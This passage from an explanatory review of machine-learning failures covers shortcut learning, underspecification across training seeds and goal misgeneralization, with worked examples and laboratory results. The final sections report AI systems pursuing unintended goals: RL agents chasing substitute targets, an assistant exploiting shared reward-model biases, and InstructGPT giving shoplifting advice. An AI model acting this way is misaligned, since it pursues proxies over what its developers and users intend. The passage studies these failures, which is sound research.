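The researchers created this correlation themselves. They also looked for naturally occurring ones in released models, with mixed results. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with reworded instructions from the same domain and 0.48 with instructions from another domain. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both cases. These laboratory tests don't show how often such errors affect users.

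Shortcuts can also make hallucinations more confident. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented profiles of 20,000 people and varied how strongly a surname predicted facts such as the person's birthplace. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights on some of the profiles and taught them to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models gave that answer, and the larger models did no better. If a surname gives the right birthplace 90% of the time, a confident guess about an unfamiliar person is a good way to reduce average loss, even though the developer wanted no guess.

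This limits the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used, which detects guesses because they vary. A model that guesses from a surname may give the same wrong answer every time. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and other models SimpleQA questions, the answers were more consistent if the subjects of the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment, because facts about such pairs may also be better known.

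Some superficial cues have no detectable effect on a capable model. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) tested cues such as the length and order of the answer options on 100 medical exam questions. Their effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 5–6%, which was indistinguishable from the model's ordinary variation. Their effect on the smaller Flash-Lite was 9–16%, which was large enough to distinguish from such variation.

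### A failure with no approximation, estimation or optimization error

A small invented example shows how a model can fail badly when all three terms are exactly zero. A classifier sees two features. The stable feature matches the correct label 90% of the time, in training and in use. The shortcut matches it 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in use. Given the label, the two features are independent of each other, which fixes how often each combination occurs:

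| Features that match the label | Training distribution P | Deployment distribution Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 45% |
| Only the shortcut | 9.5% | 5% |
| Only the stable feature | 4.5% | 45% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 5% |

When the features agree, the best prediction is the one they agree on. When they disagree, the shortcut is right in 9.5 out of 14 cases on P, or 68%, so the Bayes predictor always follows the shortcut. Its error rate is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5% on P and 50% on Q. Following the stable feature would give an error rate of 10% on both.

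If the model class contains the shortcut rule, the training set is large and training finds the minimum, then the trained model is the Bayes predictor for P. Its approximation, estimation and optimization errors are all zero, so the failure appears only in the shift term. The model's error rate rises from 5% on P to 50% on Q, which makes the shift term 50 − 5 = 45 points. The lowest possible error rate also rises, from 5% on P to 10% on Q, so the excess risk on Q is 45 − 5 = 40 points.

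Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes a general version of this example. Let γ be the stable feature's correlation with the label and ρ the shortcut's correlation with it in training. A feature that matches the label 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so here γ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows the shortcut whenever ρ is greater than γ. If the shortcut's correlation in use is ρ′, the model's error rate on Q then exceeds that of the stable rule by

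(γ − ρ′)/2

which is (0.8 − 0)/2, or 40 points, in the example.

More data from P makes the failure more certain. If a learner picks whichever of the two features makes fewer training errors, it chooses the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ − γ)²/8), where n is the number of examples. This lower bound is 71% for 1,000 examples and over 99.999% for 10,000.

Learning a shortcut does not always lead to failure. If the shortcut still matched the label 92% of the time in deployment, following it would give an error rate of 8%, lower than the stable feature's 10%. Li therefore distinguishes three things that researchers often conflate: training gives the shortcut some weight, the model's decisions follow it, and the model does worse in deployment as a result. Only the third depends on Q.

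A medical model can pass a test at a new hospital while still relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube might do well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

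The two-feature example violates the assumption that P and Q are the same. An engineer looking only at P could not have foreseen the problem, because nothing in P indicates which feature will stay accurate on Q. Neither a larger model nor longer training would lower the error rate on Q. The engineer needs examples in which the shortcut matches the label less often, or outside knowledge about which feature to trust.

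### When the stable feature would have been enough

When the stable feature always matches the label, a model that follows it makes no mistakes on either distribution, so the shortcut is unnecessary for accuracy. Networks often rely on shortcuts even then, and the explanation must be how training selects among rules that fit the training data.

One explanation for shortcut learning is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first and sometimes to stop there. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that a network learned color almost immediately and digit shape only later when trained on a version of a digit-recognition benchmark in which color usually predicts the digit.

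"Simple" is vague, but Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replace it with a quantity they can calculate for linear networks. Suppose 95% of the data lie in a cluster where the shortcut holds and 5% in a cluster where it doesn't. The cluster centers lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance within each cluster is 0.1. Training fits each direction at a speed proportional to the cluster's share of the data plus the variance. That sum is 1.05 for the shortcut and 0.15 for the exceptions, so training fits the shortcut seven times as fast.

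The imbalance also remains after training. Each direction's final weight is its share divided by the same sum, which gives 0.90 for the shortcut and 0.33 for the exceptions. If the variance were zero, both weights would be 1. The shortcut's lasting influence therefore depends on both how common the examples are and how much they vary within each cluster.

#### Statistical and geometric skew

In 2021, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Anders Andreassen and Behnam Neyshabur described two properties of training data, statistical skew and geometric skew, that can push gradient descent toward a shortcut even when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly.

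Statistical skew concerns the time training takes. Let both features take the values +1 and −1, with the shortcut matching the label 95% of the time, and train a logistic regression from zero in very small steps. Its weights develop as follows, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by their size:

| Training time | Weight of the stable feature | Weight of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
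| 1,000 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 1.5 |

The stable feature's weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, while the shortcut's weight stays near ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5. So training a thousand times longer reduces the shortcut's relative weight only from about 25% to 11%.

This model still classifies every input correctly, because the stable feature has the larger weight. Li proves that the same holds for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, as long as the stable feature is perfect. But suppose a blurry image in deployment shows the stable feature at a fifth of its usual strength, and the shortcut points to the wrong class. After a training time of 1,000, the stable feature contributes 1.2 and the shortcut contributes 1.5, so the model misclassifies the image. After 1,000,000, the stable feature contributes 2.6, which is more than the shortcut, and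 the model classifies the image correctly. Because longer training fixes the mistake, it counts as optimization error, but that error is tiny. At a training time of 1,000, the average logistic loss on P is only about 0.001 above its lower limit of zero.

Geometric skew concerns memorization. If a linear classifier can fit all its training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns toward the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its correct label. Alavi (2026) notes in *Peel, Don't Whack* that this solution can rely on shortcuts even when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly.

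To see why, take 1,000 training examples in which the stable feature has a size of 1 and the shortcut a size of 2. The shortcut is right in 999 examples and wrong in one. Each example also has a private feature of size 4, such as a random pattern of noise, which the model can use to memorize it. Following only the stable feature takes a weight of 1, so the squared length of the weight vector is 1. But the model can do better by giving a weight of about ⅓ to the stable feature, to the shortcut and to the exception's private feature:

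- ordinary example: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 2 = 1
- memorized exception: ⅓ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 + ⅓ × 4 = 1
- new exception: ⅓ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = −⅓

The squared length is now only about ⅓, so training approaches this solution. It classifies every training example correctly and gets every new exception wrong, because the memorized noise doesn't recur.

With 5,000 examples and five exceptions, memorizing the exceptions requires more total weight. The best weights are about 0.6 for the stable feature, 0.2 for the shortcut and 0.2 for each of the five private features. A new exception scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it is classified correctly. Using five times as much data has raised accuracy on new exceptions from 0% to 100%.

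This failure is an estimation problem in a small subgroup, so it barely affects the three terms. If exceptions make up 0.1% of P, estimation and optimization error add up to only 0.1 points. (The split between them is again arbitrary, because both the max-margin rule and the stable rule fit the training set.) But the error within the subgroup is 100 points, so if half of the inputs in deployment are exceptions, the model is wrong half the time. An engineer could find the problem by measuring the error for each subgroup and could fix it with more data, which would not have helped in the example where the shortcut beat the stable feature.

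#### Is distribution shift to blame?

In 2023, Aahlad Puli and colleagues blamed shortcut learning on the standard combination of gradient descent and cross-entropy (the logistic loss and its version for more than two classes), because it favors large margins. They argued against blaming distribution shift, since the data contain everything a model needs when the stable feature determines the label. They proposed using losses that control the margin instead.

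The argument is convincing for the example with 1,000 images. The stable rule fits the same data perfectly, so a different training preference could have found it without new examples. The argument doesn't carry over to the case where the shortcut is more accurate on P. There the shortcut lowers the average loss, so any procedure that minimizes that loss will use it. Shift also determines how much damage a shortcut does. In the example with 1,000 images, the same model is wrong on 0.1% of P and could be wrong on half of Q.

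Lim and colleagues think large margins are only part of the cause. They show that variance within clusters can make the shortcut dominate a linear network's decisions even when the margin is controlled. They found similar patterns in experiments with larger networks.

Randomness in training also seems to affect shortcut learning. In experiments by Li and colleagues, networks relied less on color when trained with smaller batches, which make each weight update noisier, but more on color when the images contained noise. Their theory explains the effect of batch size by assuming that the network has separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature, which may not be true of large networks. If the batch-size result holds more widely, it is another case in which a less exact optimizer produces a better model.

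### Changing what the model relies on

Attempts to remove shortcuts provide further evidence about their cause. One approach is group-robust training, which minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average over everyone. Applied to the example with a 90% stable feature and a 95% shortcut, with groups defined by whether the shortcut is right, it has to choose between these rules:

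| Rule | Accuracy on P | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the stable feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 0% for the shortcut and 90% for the stable feature, so group-robust training selects the stable feature. This lowers accuracy on P by 5 points. The classical decomposition counts those 5 points as optimization error, because the trained model has a higher population risk than the empirical-risk minimizer. It therefore attributes a defect to the model that works in deployment and none to the one that fails.

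Another approach keeps the network's earlier layers and retrains only the last one, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the two-feature example, logistic regression initially gives the stable feature a weight of ln 9 (about 2.2) and the shortcut a weight of ln 19 (about 2.9). After retraining on balanced data, the shortcut's weight is zero and worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%. When this works in a real network, the earlier layers must already have computed the stable feature, and the last layer gave it too little weight. The network would not need to be larger, since it could already represent a solution.

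Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that the last layer's use of features explains only part of the error that shortcuts cause. They compared a network trained on data with a shortcut to one trained on clean data, then retrained some layers of the first network on clean data to measure how much of the added error disappeared. For example, if the clean network has an error rate of 5% and the other has 35%, and retraining the last layer lowers the 35% to 15%, then 20 of the 30 added percentage points came from how the last layer used the features. The other 10 came from earlier layers that no longer provided the intended features.

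Tsoy and Konstantinov found in laboratory experiments with three image datasets and four architectures that no single block of layers caused all the damage. The early layers caused damage mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the deeper ones by losing features that were useful on clean data. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that they doubt that any one method of repairing particular layers will work in general. So "learned but underused" describes only some of the damage, and retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that earlier layers have lost.

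Group-robust training and last-layer retraining usually require someone to know what the shortcut is and label the groups. Alavi studies editing training images instead, for example by replacing the background, so that a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. However, real data contain several shortcuts, and removing one can make a model worse for some people.

Suppose the stable feature matches the label 90% of the time and two independent shortcuts match it 95% and 80% of the time. In Alavi's linear model, the features vote with strengths of about 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. These are the results for inputs on which the stable feature is right:

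| Shortcuts removed | Only the 95% shortcut is wrong | Both shortcuts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 + 1.4 − 2.9 = 0.7, correct | 2.2 − 1.4 − 2.9 = −2.1, wrong |
| The 80% shortcut | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, wrong | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, wrong |
| The 95% shortcut | 2.2 + 1.4 = 3.6, correct | 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8, correct |

Removing the weaker shortcut makes the model fail on a group it used to get right, because that shortcut had been helping to counteract the stronger one. Removing only the stronger shortcut raises worst-group accuracy on these inputs from 0% to 100%. An engineer therefore doesn't have to find every shortcut, but the order of removal matters.

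An automatic editor may also change the object itself, turning a cat into something like a dog while keeping the label "cat". With the stronger shortcut removed, the example tolerates up to 12.5% of such edits before some group fails. It may tolerate none if the training data are otherwise free of noise and the model fits them perfectly. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single such edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to 0% after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance.

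Alavi also tested the method on image benchmarks, including Waterbirds, in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, another benchmark with known shortcuts, the software beat the methods that use group labels when it chose from a list of exact edits that included the right ones. When it generated the edits itself, it still beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but by less than with the exact edits.

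## Underspecification: equal test scores, different behavior

When a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule, every well-trained model follows it. Other failures vary from model to model. Two training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, can produce models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

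*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a study led by researchers at Google, calls this underspecification. In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. These predictors may behave very differently in deployment.

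They contrast this with structural failures, in which every predictor that does well on the training distribution shares the same defect. The melanoma classifier's reliance on surgical ink may be an example. An engineer can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by retraining. Suppose five spam filters with different seeds all have an error rate of 8% on P, and do as follows on the email of the company that buys them:

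| Kind of failure | Error rates of the five filters on Q | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 15%, 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 15% |
| Underspecification | 9%, 10%, 14%, 19%, 23% | 15% |

The average shift term is 7 points in both rows. In the structural case, retraining with another seed won't help, so the engineer has to change the data or the objective. In the underspecified case, the pipeline has already produced a good filter, but nobody could identify it using held-out email from P.

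Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, use "underspecified" in a second sense, to describe a prompt that omits a requirement, for example that a travel assistant should mention visas. The language models they tested met an omitted requirement almost perfectly in 41.1% of cases, but large losses of accuracy after a model update were nearly twice as common for omitted requirements as for stated ones. A developer can try to fix such a prompt by adding the missing requirement. Underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense lies in the training data and the validation procedure, and a model can have it even if its instructions are complete.

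### An epidemic with two forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Let s and i be the shares of people who are susceptible and infectious. An infectious person infects β others per day when everyone is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average, so

change in i per day = βsi − i/D

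At the start, s is close to 1, and the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Daily counts of infectious people from the first weeks therefore reveal only this difference. Two very different diseases can produce the same counts:

| | β = 0.8, D = 2 | β = 0.4, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| People infected by one early case (βD) | 1.6 | 4 |
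| Largest share infectious at once | 8% | 40% |
| Early growth rate if contacts halve | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |

The third row follows from the formula 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). A hospital planner would need five times as many beds for the second disease. Halving contacts between people would end the first epidemic but only slow the second.

Both pairs of numbers fit the early data equally well, and so does any other pair with β − 1/D = 0.3. The starting values of the fitting procedure may therefore determine the forecast. More precise counts from the same weeks would hardly help distinguish the diseases, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would, because D and the growth rate together determine β. Later counts would also distinguish them, since growth slows as people recover and become immune, but by then the forecast is less useful.

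### Fifty networks and a thousand genetic scores

To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues ran laboratory experiments in several fields. They trained sets of nearly identical models and compared them on stress tests, which check requirements other than average performance on held-out data.

Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, differing only in their random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, sampling noise would account for only about 0.2 points. The seed mattered much less on brightened images, where accuracy was 60.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A network that did well on one kind of corruption didn't necessarily do well on another.

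The medical experiments gave similar results. One pipeline detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten models from this pipeline did about equally well in standard validation, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. In another pipeline, which identifies skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types varied more. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes both pipelines as research precursors of medical applications, so these failures did not occur in patient care.

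Hospital records contain physiological information, such as blood test results, and operational information, such as when doctors ordered the tests. Both can help predict acute kidney injury. Operational information helps because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. When the researchers altered this information, models with similar accuracy on the original records differed in how many of their predictions changed. How much a model relied on the hospital's routine therefore depended partly on arbitrary choices in training, and that reliance could matter at a hospital with a different routine.

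The genetic study shows that linear models can have the same problem as deep networks. The researchers used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 linear risk scores for pressure inside the eye. People often inherit neighboring genetic variants together, so a score can use any one of several variants with almost the same result. But which variants are inherited together differs between populations. The scores' accuracy among British participants barely predicted their accuracy among non-British participants, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship).

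### Large pretrained models

Pretraining might remove most of this variation, because it exposes a model to far more data than a single task provides. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested this in the laboratory with Granite-Speech-2B, a released language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six seeds. Every run began with the same weights, so the seed could affect only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the order of the recordings.

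| Test recordings | Gap in word error rate between best and worst seed |
|---|---|
| Held-out audiobooks | 0.04 points |
| Common Voice, recorded by volunteers | 8.57 points |
| Black speakers in Fair-Speech, a test of fairness | 4.68 points |

The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. Three seeds of a larger version of the model, with 8 billion weights, also differed far more on Common Voice (2.66 points) than on audiobooks (0.06 points).

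More training had mixed effects on the variation between seeds. Going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings increased it by 37%, and making three passes through the data instead of one increased it by 20% on the main fairness measure. Extending the data to 960 hours, including more varied recordings, weakened the effect of the seed on most measures but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that variety helps more than quantity, but a smaller experiment designed to separate the two was inconclusive.

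### Equal risk, equal error terms

Approximation, estimation and optimization error cannot capture this difference. Suppose two networks come from the same model class and training set and have equal population risk, like the two spam filters that made their mistakes on different kinds of email. Once we fix an empirical-risk minimizer, only the optimization error depends on which network training returned, and it depends only on that network's population risk. The two networks therefore have the same excess risk and the same three error terms.

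The uniqueness assumption fails here because several functions have equal population risk. More data from P can't separate them, whereas it can separate functions that tie only on the training examples, since their population risks may differ.

The shift term can differ between A and B, since they may have different risks on Q. D'Amour and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. They construct a shift in the inputs that greatly increases one network's error but has little effect on another network with an independently drawn first layer, although both do equally well on P. But the shift term is defined for one trained model at a time, so an engineer who has trained only one can't tell whether a large shift term comes from the data or from an unlucky seed.

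In practice, models' test scores are only approximately equal, so their excess risk may differ slightly. Those small differences can be misleading when choosing a model. For example, the speech model with the lowest error on audiobooks was the worst one on Common Voice.

### Is it ordinary variance?

A skeptic could object that retraining always produces somewhat different models, and that statisticians already call this variance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides a good test of this objection.

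Jordan trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The best network scored 1.4 points higher on the test set than the worst. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of networks on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Most of the differences in test score therefore depended on the particular images in the test set.

The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points. If each network's mistakes on different images were independent, chance alone would give 0.145 points. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation for the networks' true accuracy on P of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points.

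The differences are larger under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on different kinds of images:

| Test distribution | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to imitate the original | 0.071 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, made up of sketches | 0.257 points |

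The skeptic is therefore right that underspecification is a form of variance. However, the variance is in the risk on Q, while a model's held-out score measures its risk on P. Jordan does not know why the variance grows under shift.

Some training runs do differ substantially on P. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 2.08 points. Training several models and keeping the one with the best held-out score is sensible when they differ this much, but it amounts to choosing at random when they tie on P.

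A larger test set doesn't remove the differences between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their test of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the confidence interval for one fairness measure became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

This affects claims that one system is better than another. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Two runs of the same system will therefore differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, only 5% of the time. For the speech model's gap between ethnic groups, relative to its overall error rate, σ was 0.108, so two systems trained once each would have to differ by about 0.30 to pass this threshold. The threshold is rough because σ comes from only six runs by Ginjala and colleagues. *Accounting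 for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a similar term to comparisons of medical imaging models and uses simulations to calculate how much more evidence a claim of superiority then requires.

### Does it need a shift to matter?

If P and Q are identical, tied models have the same average loss in deployment. A company that cares only about the average can then use any of them, so this objection is partly correct.

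But models with equal test scores can make their mistakes on different people. The skin-condition models had stable overall accuracy, while their accuracy for individual skin types depended more on the seed. Some of that variation may be noise, because a subgroup contains fewer patients than the whole test set, and trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs. Individual predictions give clearer evidence. Jordan's 60,000 networks were almost equally accurate overall, but 36.2% of them classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly and the rest did not. If the image were a patient's scan, the diagnosis would depend on the seed. Such differences matter even without distribution shift if the concern is something other than average risk.

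### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. One measures performance separately for different groups, such as skin types. Another uses data from a shifted distribution, such as images from a new camera. The third changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, or should affect it in a known way, and checks the model's response. The experiment with altered hospital records used this third kind. Running the tests on several retrained models shows which requirements a model from the pipeline meets only by chance.

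A stress test can check only requirements that someone has thought of. D'Amour and Heller expect developers to revise their tests repeatedly, since the requirements and the world change. They also note that medical researchers have long used external validation (tests on data from elsewhere) and that reporting guidelines for medical studies include it.

Training many models and keeping the one that does best on a stress test may not produce a model that is robust on other data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter a network's prediction. For handwritten digits, networks whose random seeds made them unusually robust on one test set were also unusually robust on a second. For the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation between robustness on the two test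 sets was as low as 31.1%, so robustness on one was a poor predictor of robustness on the other.

### Ensembles

Another response is to combine the predictions of several models, called an ensemble. In the epidemic example, averaging the two forecasts would give a peak of 24%, which is wrong for both diseases. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging isn't guaranteed to help.

A simple calculation shows when it does. Suppose each model's error on an input consists of a part b that all the models share and an individual part with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the others. The average of n models then has an expected squared error of

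b² + σ²/n

Averaging models reduces the error that varies with the seed but not the structural error. If b is 1 and σ is 2, one model has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.8, but no ensemble can get below 1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found both effects in laboratory experiments on reward models. Reward models predict which of a language model's answers people would prefer, and developers use their scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The largest models matched people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, they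 ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with the language model's ordinary output:

| Summaries chosen by | Share judged better than ordinary output |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Ensembles helped more when their members differed more. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: more of the measured improvement is real when the average score is closer to what people want.

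The ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. An assistant trained on an ensemble's scores wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists. All five reward models gave lists higher scores, so averaging the scores did not reveal the error. Agreement among retrained models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

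### Adding what experts know

A developer can also rule out some of the tied models by requiring behavior that experts know to be correct. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this need not reduce accuracy on P, since an underspecified pipeline can produce many equally accurate models.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The models predicted whether a patient would survive ten years. Some predicted better survival at a more advanced cancer stage, with everything else equal. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age and cancer stage, for which a higher value should never increase predicted survival. They then trained one model with these constraints and one without.

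On held-out patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77. The constrained model followed the clinicians' expectations, while the other model's predictions rose and fell erratically as several features varied, even though it had 68,345 training examples. The researchers repeated the comparison on 300 random samples at each of 18 training-set sizes. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 training patients but made little difference with more. The difference between the two models' predictions shrank as the training sets grew, then leveled off above zero.

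Constraints can raise the approximation error because they shrink the model class, but here any increase was too small to affect the AUC. In the earlier example with the 95% shortcut, requiring the model to follow the stable feature lowered accuracy on P by 5 points. A constraint that leaves held-out performance unchanged therefore suggests that the pipeline was underspecified, while one that lowers it may be correcting a structural failure.

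This study mainly used XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, but a neural network trained on the same data also violated the clinicians' expectations. The researchers never deployed the models, and an equal AUC on old records doesn't prove that the constrained model would lead to better treatment.

They did test whether clinicians could recognize the difference. Six clinicians compared explanations of the two models' predictions for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. The more the explanations differed, the more likely the clinicians were to prefer the constrained model. Accuracy fell when the researchers imposed constraints that contradicted clinical experience.

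## Goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and training adjusts its weights so that it collects more reward. If two goals earn the same reward during training, the agent may learn either one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts pursuing the wrong goal with losing competence. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every time. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and collected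 repeated penalties. The agent did far worse than one moving at random, although it could observe the penalties and training had never rewarded it for following the bot.

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this contrast into a formal definition. It compares two explanations of the path that an agent takes. On the first, the path comes from pursuing some reward function R, and we don't know which. The probability of the path is then an average over all the candidates:

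p_agent(path) = sum over R of p(path | R) × prior(R)

The second explanation is that the path comes from a fixed rule for acting, which Langosco and colleagues call a device, and p_device is the same kind of average over these rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

They calculated both probabilities in a small grid where the goal stayed in the same place throughout training. When an agent went to the old location after the goal had moved, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. An agent that always reached the goal got the same score, so only the first agent's low reward distinguishes the two. An agent that had memorized one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere got 6.7%. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, and it is hard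 to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. But it also requires that the model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting with a little further training or a better prompt. Suppose a network can't tell coins from the background and runs past them to the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of its goal.

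### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still clearing the obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more such levels reduced it further. Obstacles and layouts already varied from level to level, but this had not helped because the coin was still always at the end of the level.

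The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just running to the right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

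In a second game, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another version, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. The researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem), so it followed color instead of shape. The training reward doesn't determine which choice is right, so the agent learned a wrong goal only if the developers wanted it to seek lines.

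The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which used up one key each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favors substitute goals like collecting keys because they are simpler or offer more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

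### An example outside games

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, on expressions such as j + o − 6. The model had to ask the user for the value of each unknown and then compute the answer. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values.

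The rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fits all ten examples as well as the intended task does. By Shah and colleagues' definition, that rule is a misgeneralized goal, though calling it a habit would be just as natural.

Their other language example may not be goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so the goal of giving informative answers earned as much reward as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first. If they preferred the harmful answers, the reward itself was wrong, and the model did what it was trained to do.

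All of these are laboratory results. Many of the tests were designed to produce the failure, so, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they provide little evidence about how often it happens in practice.

### Which error term applies?

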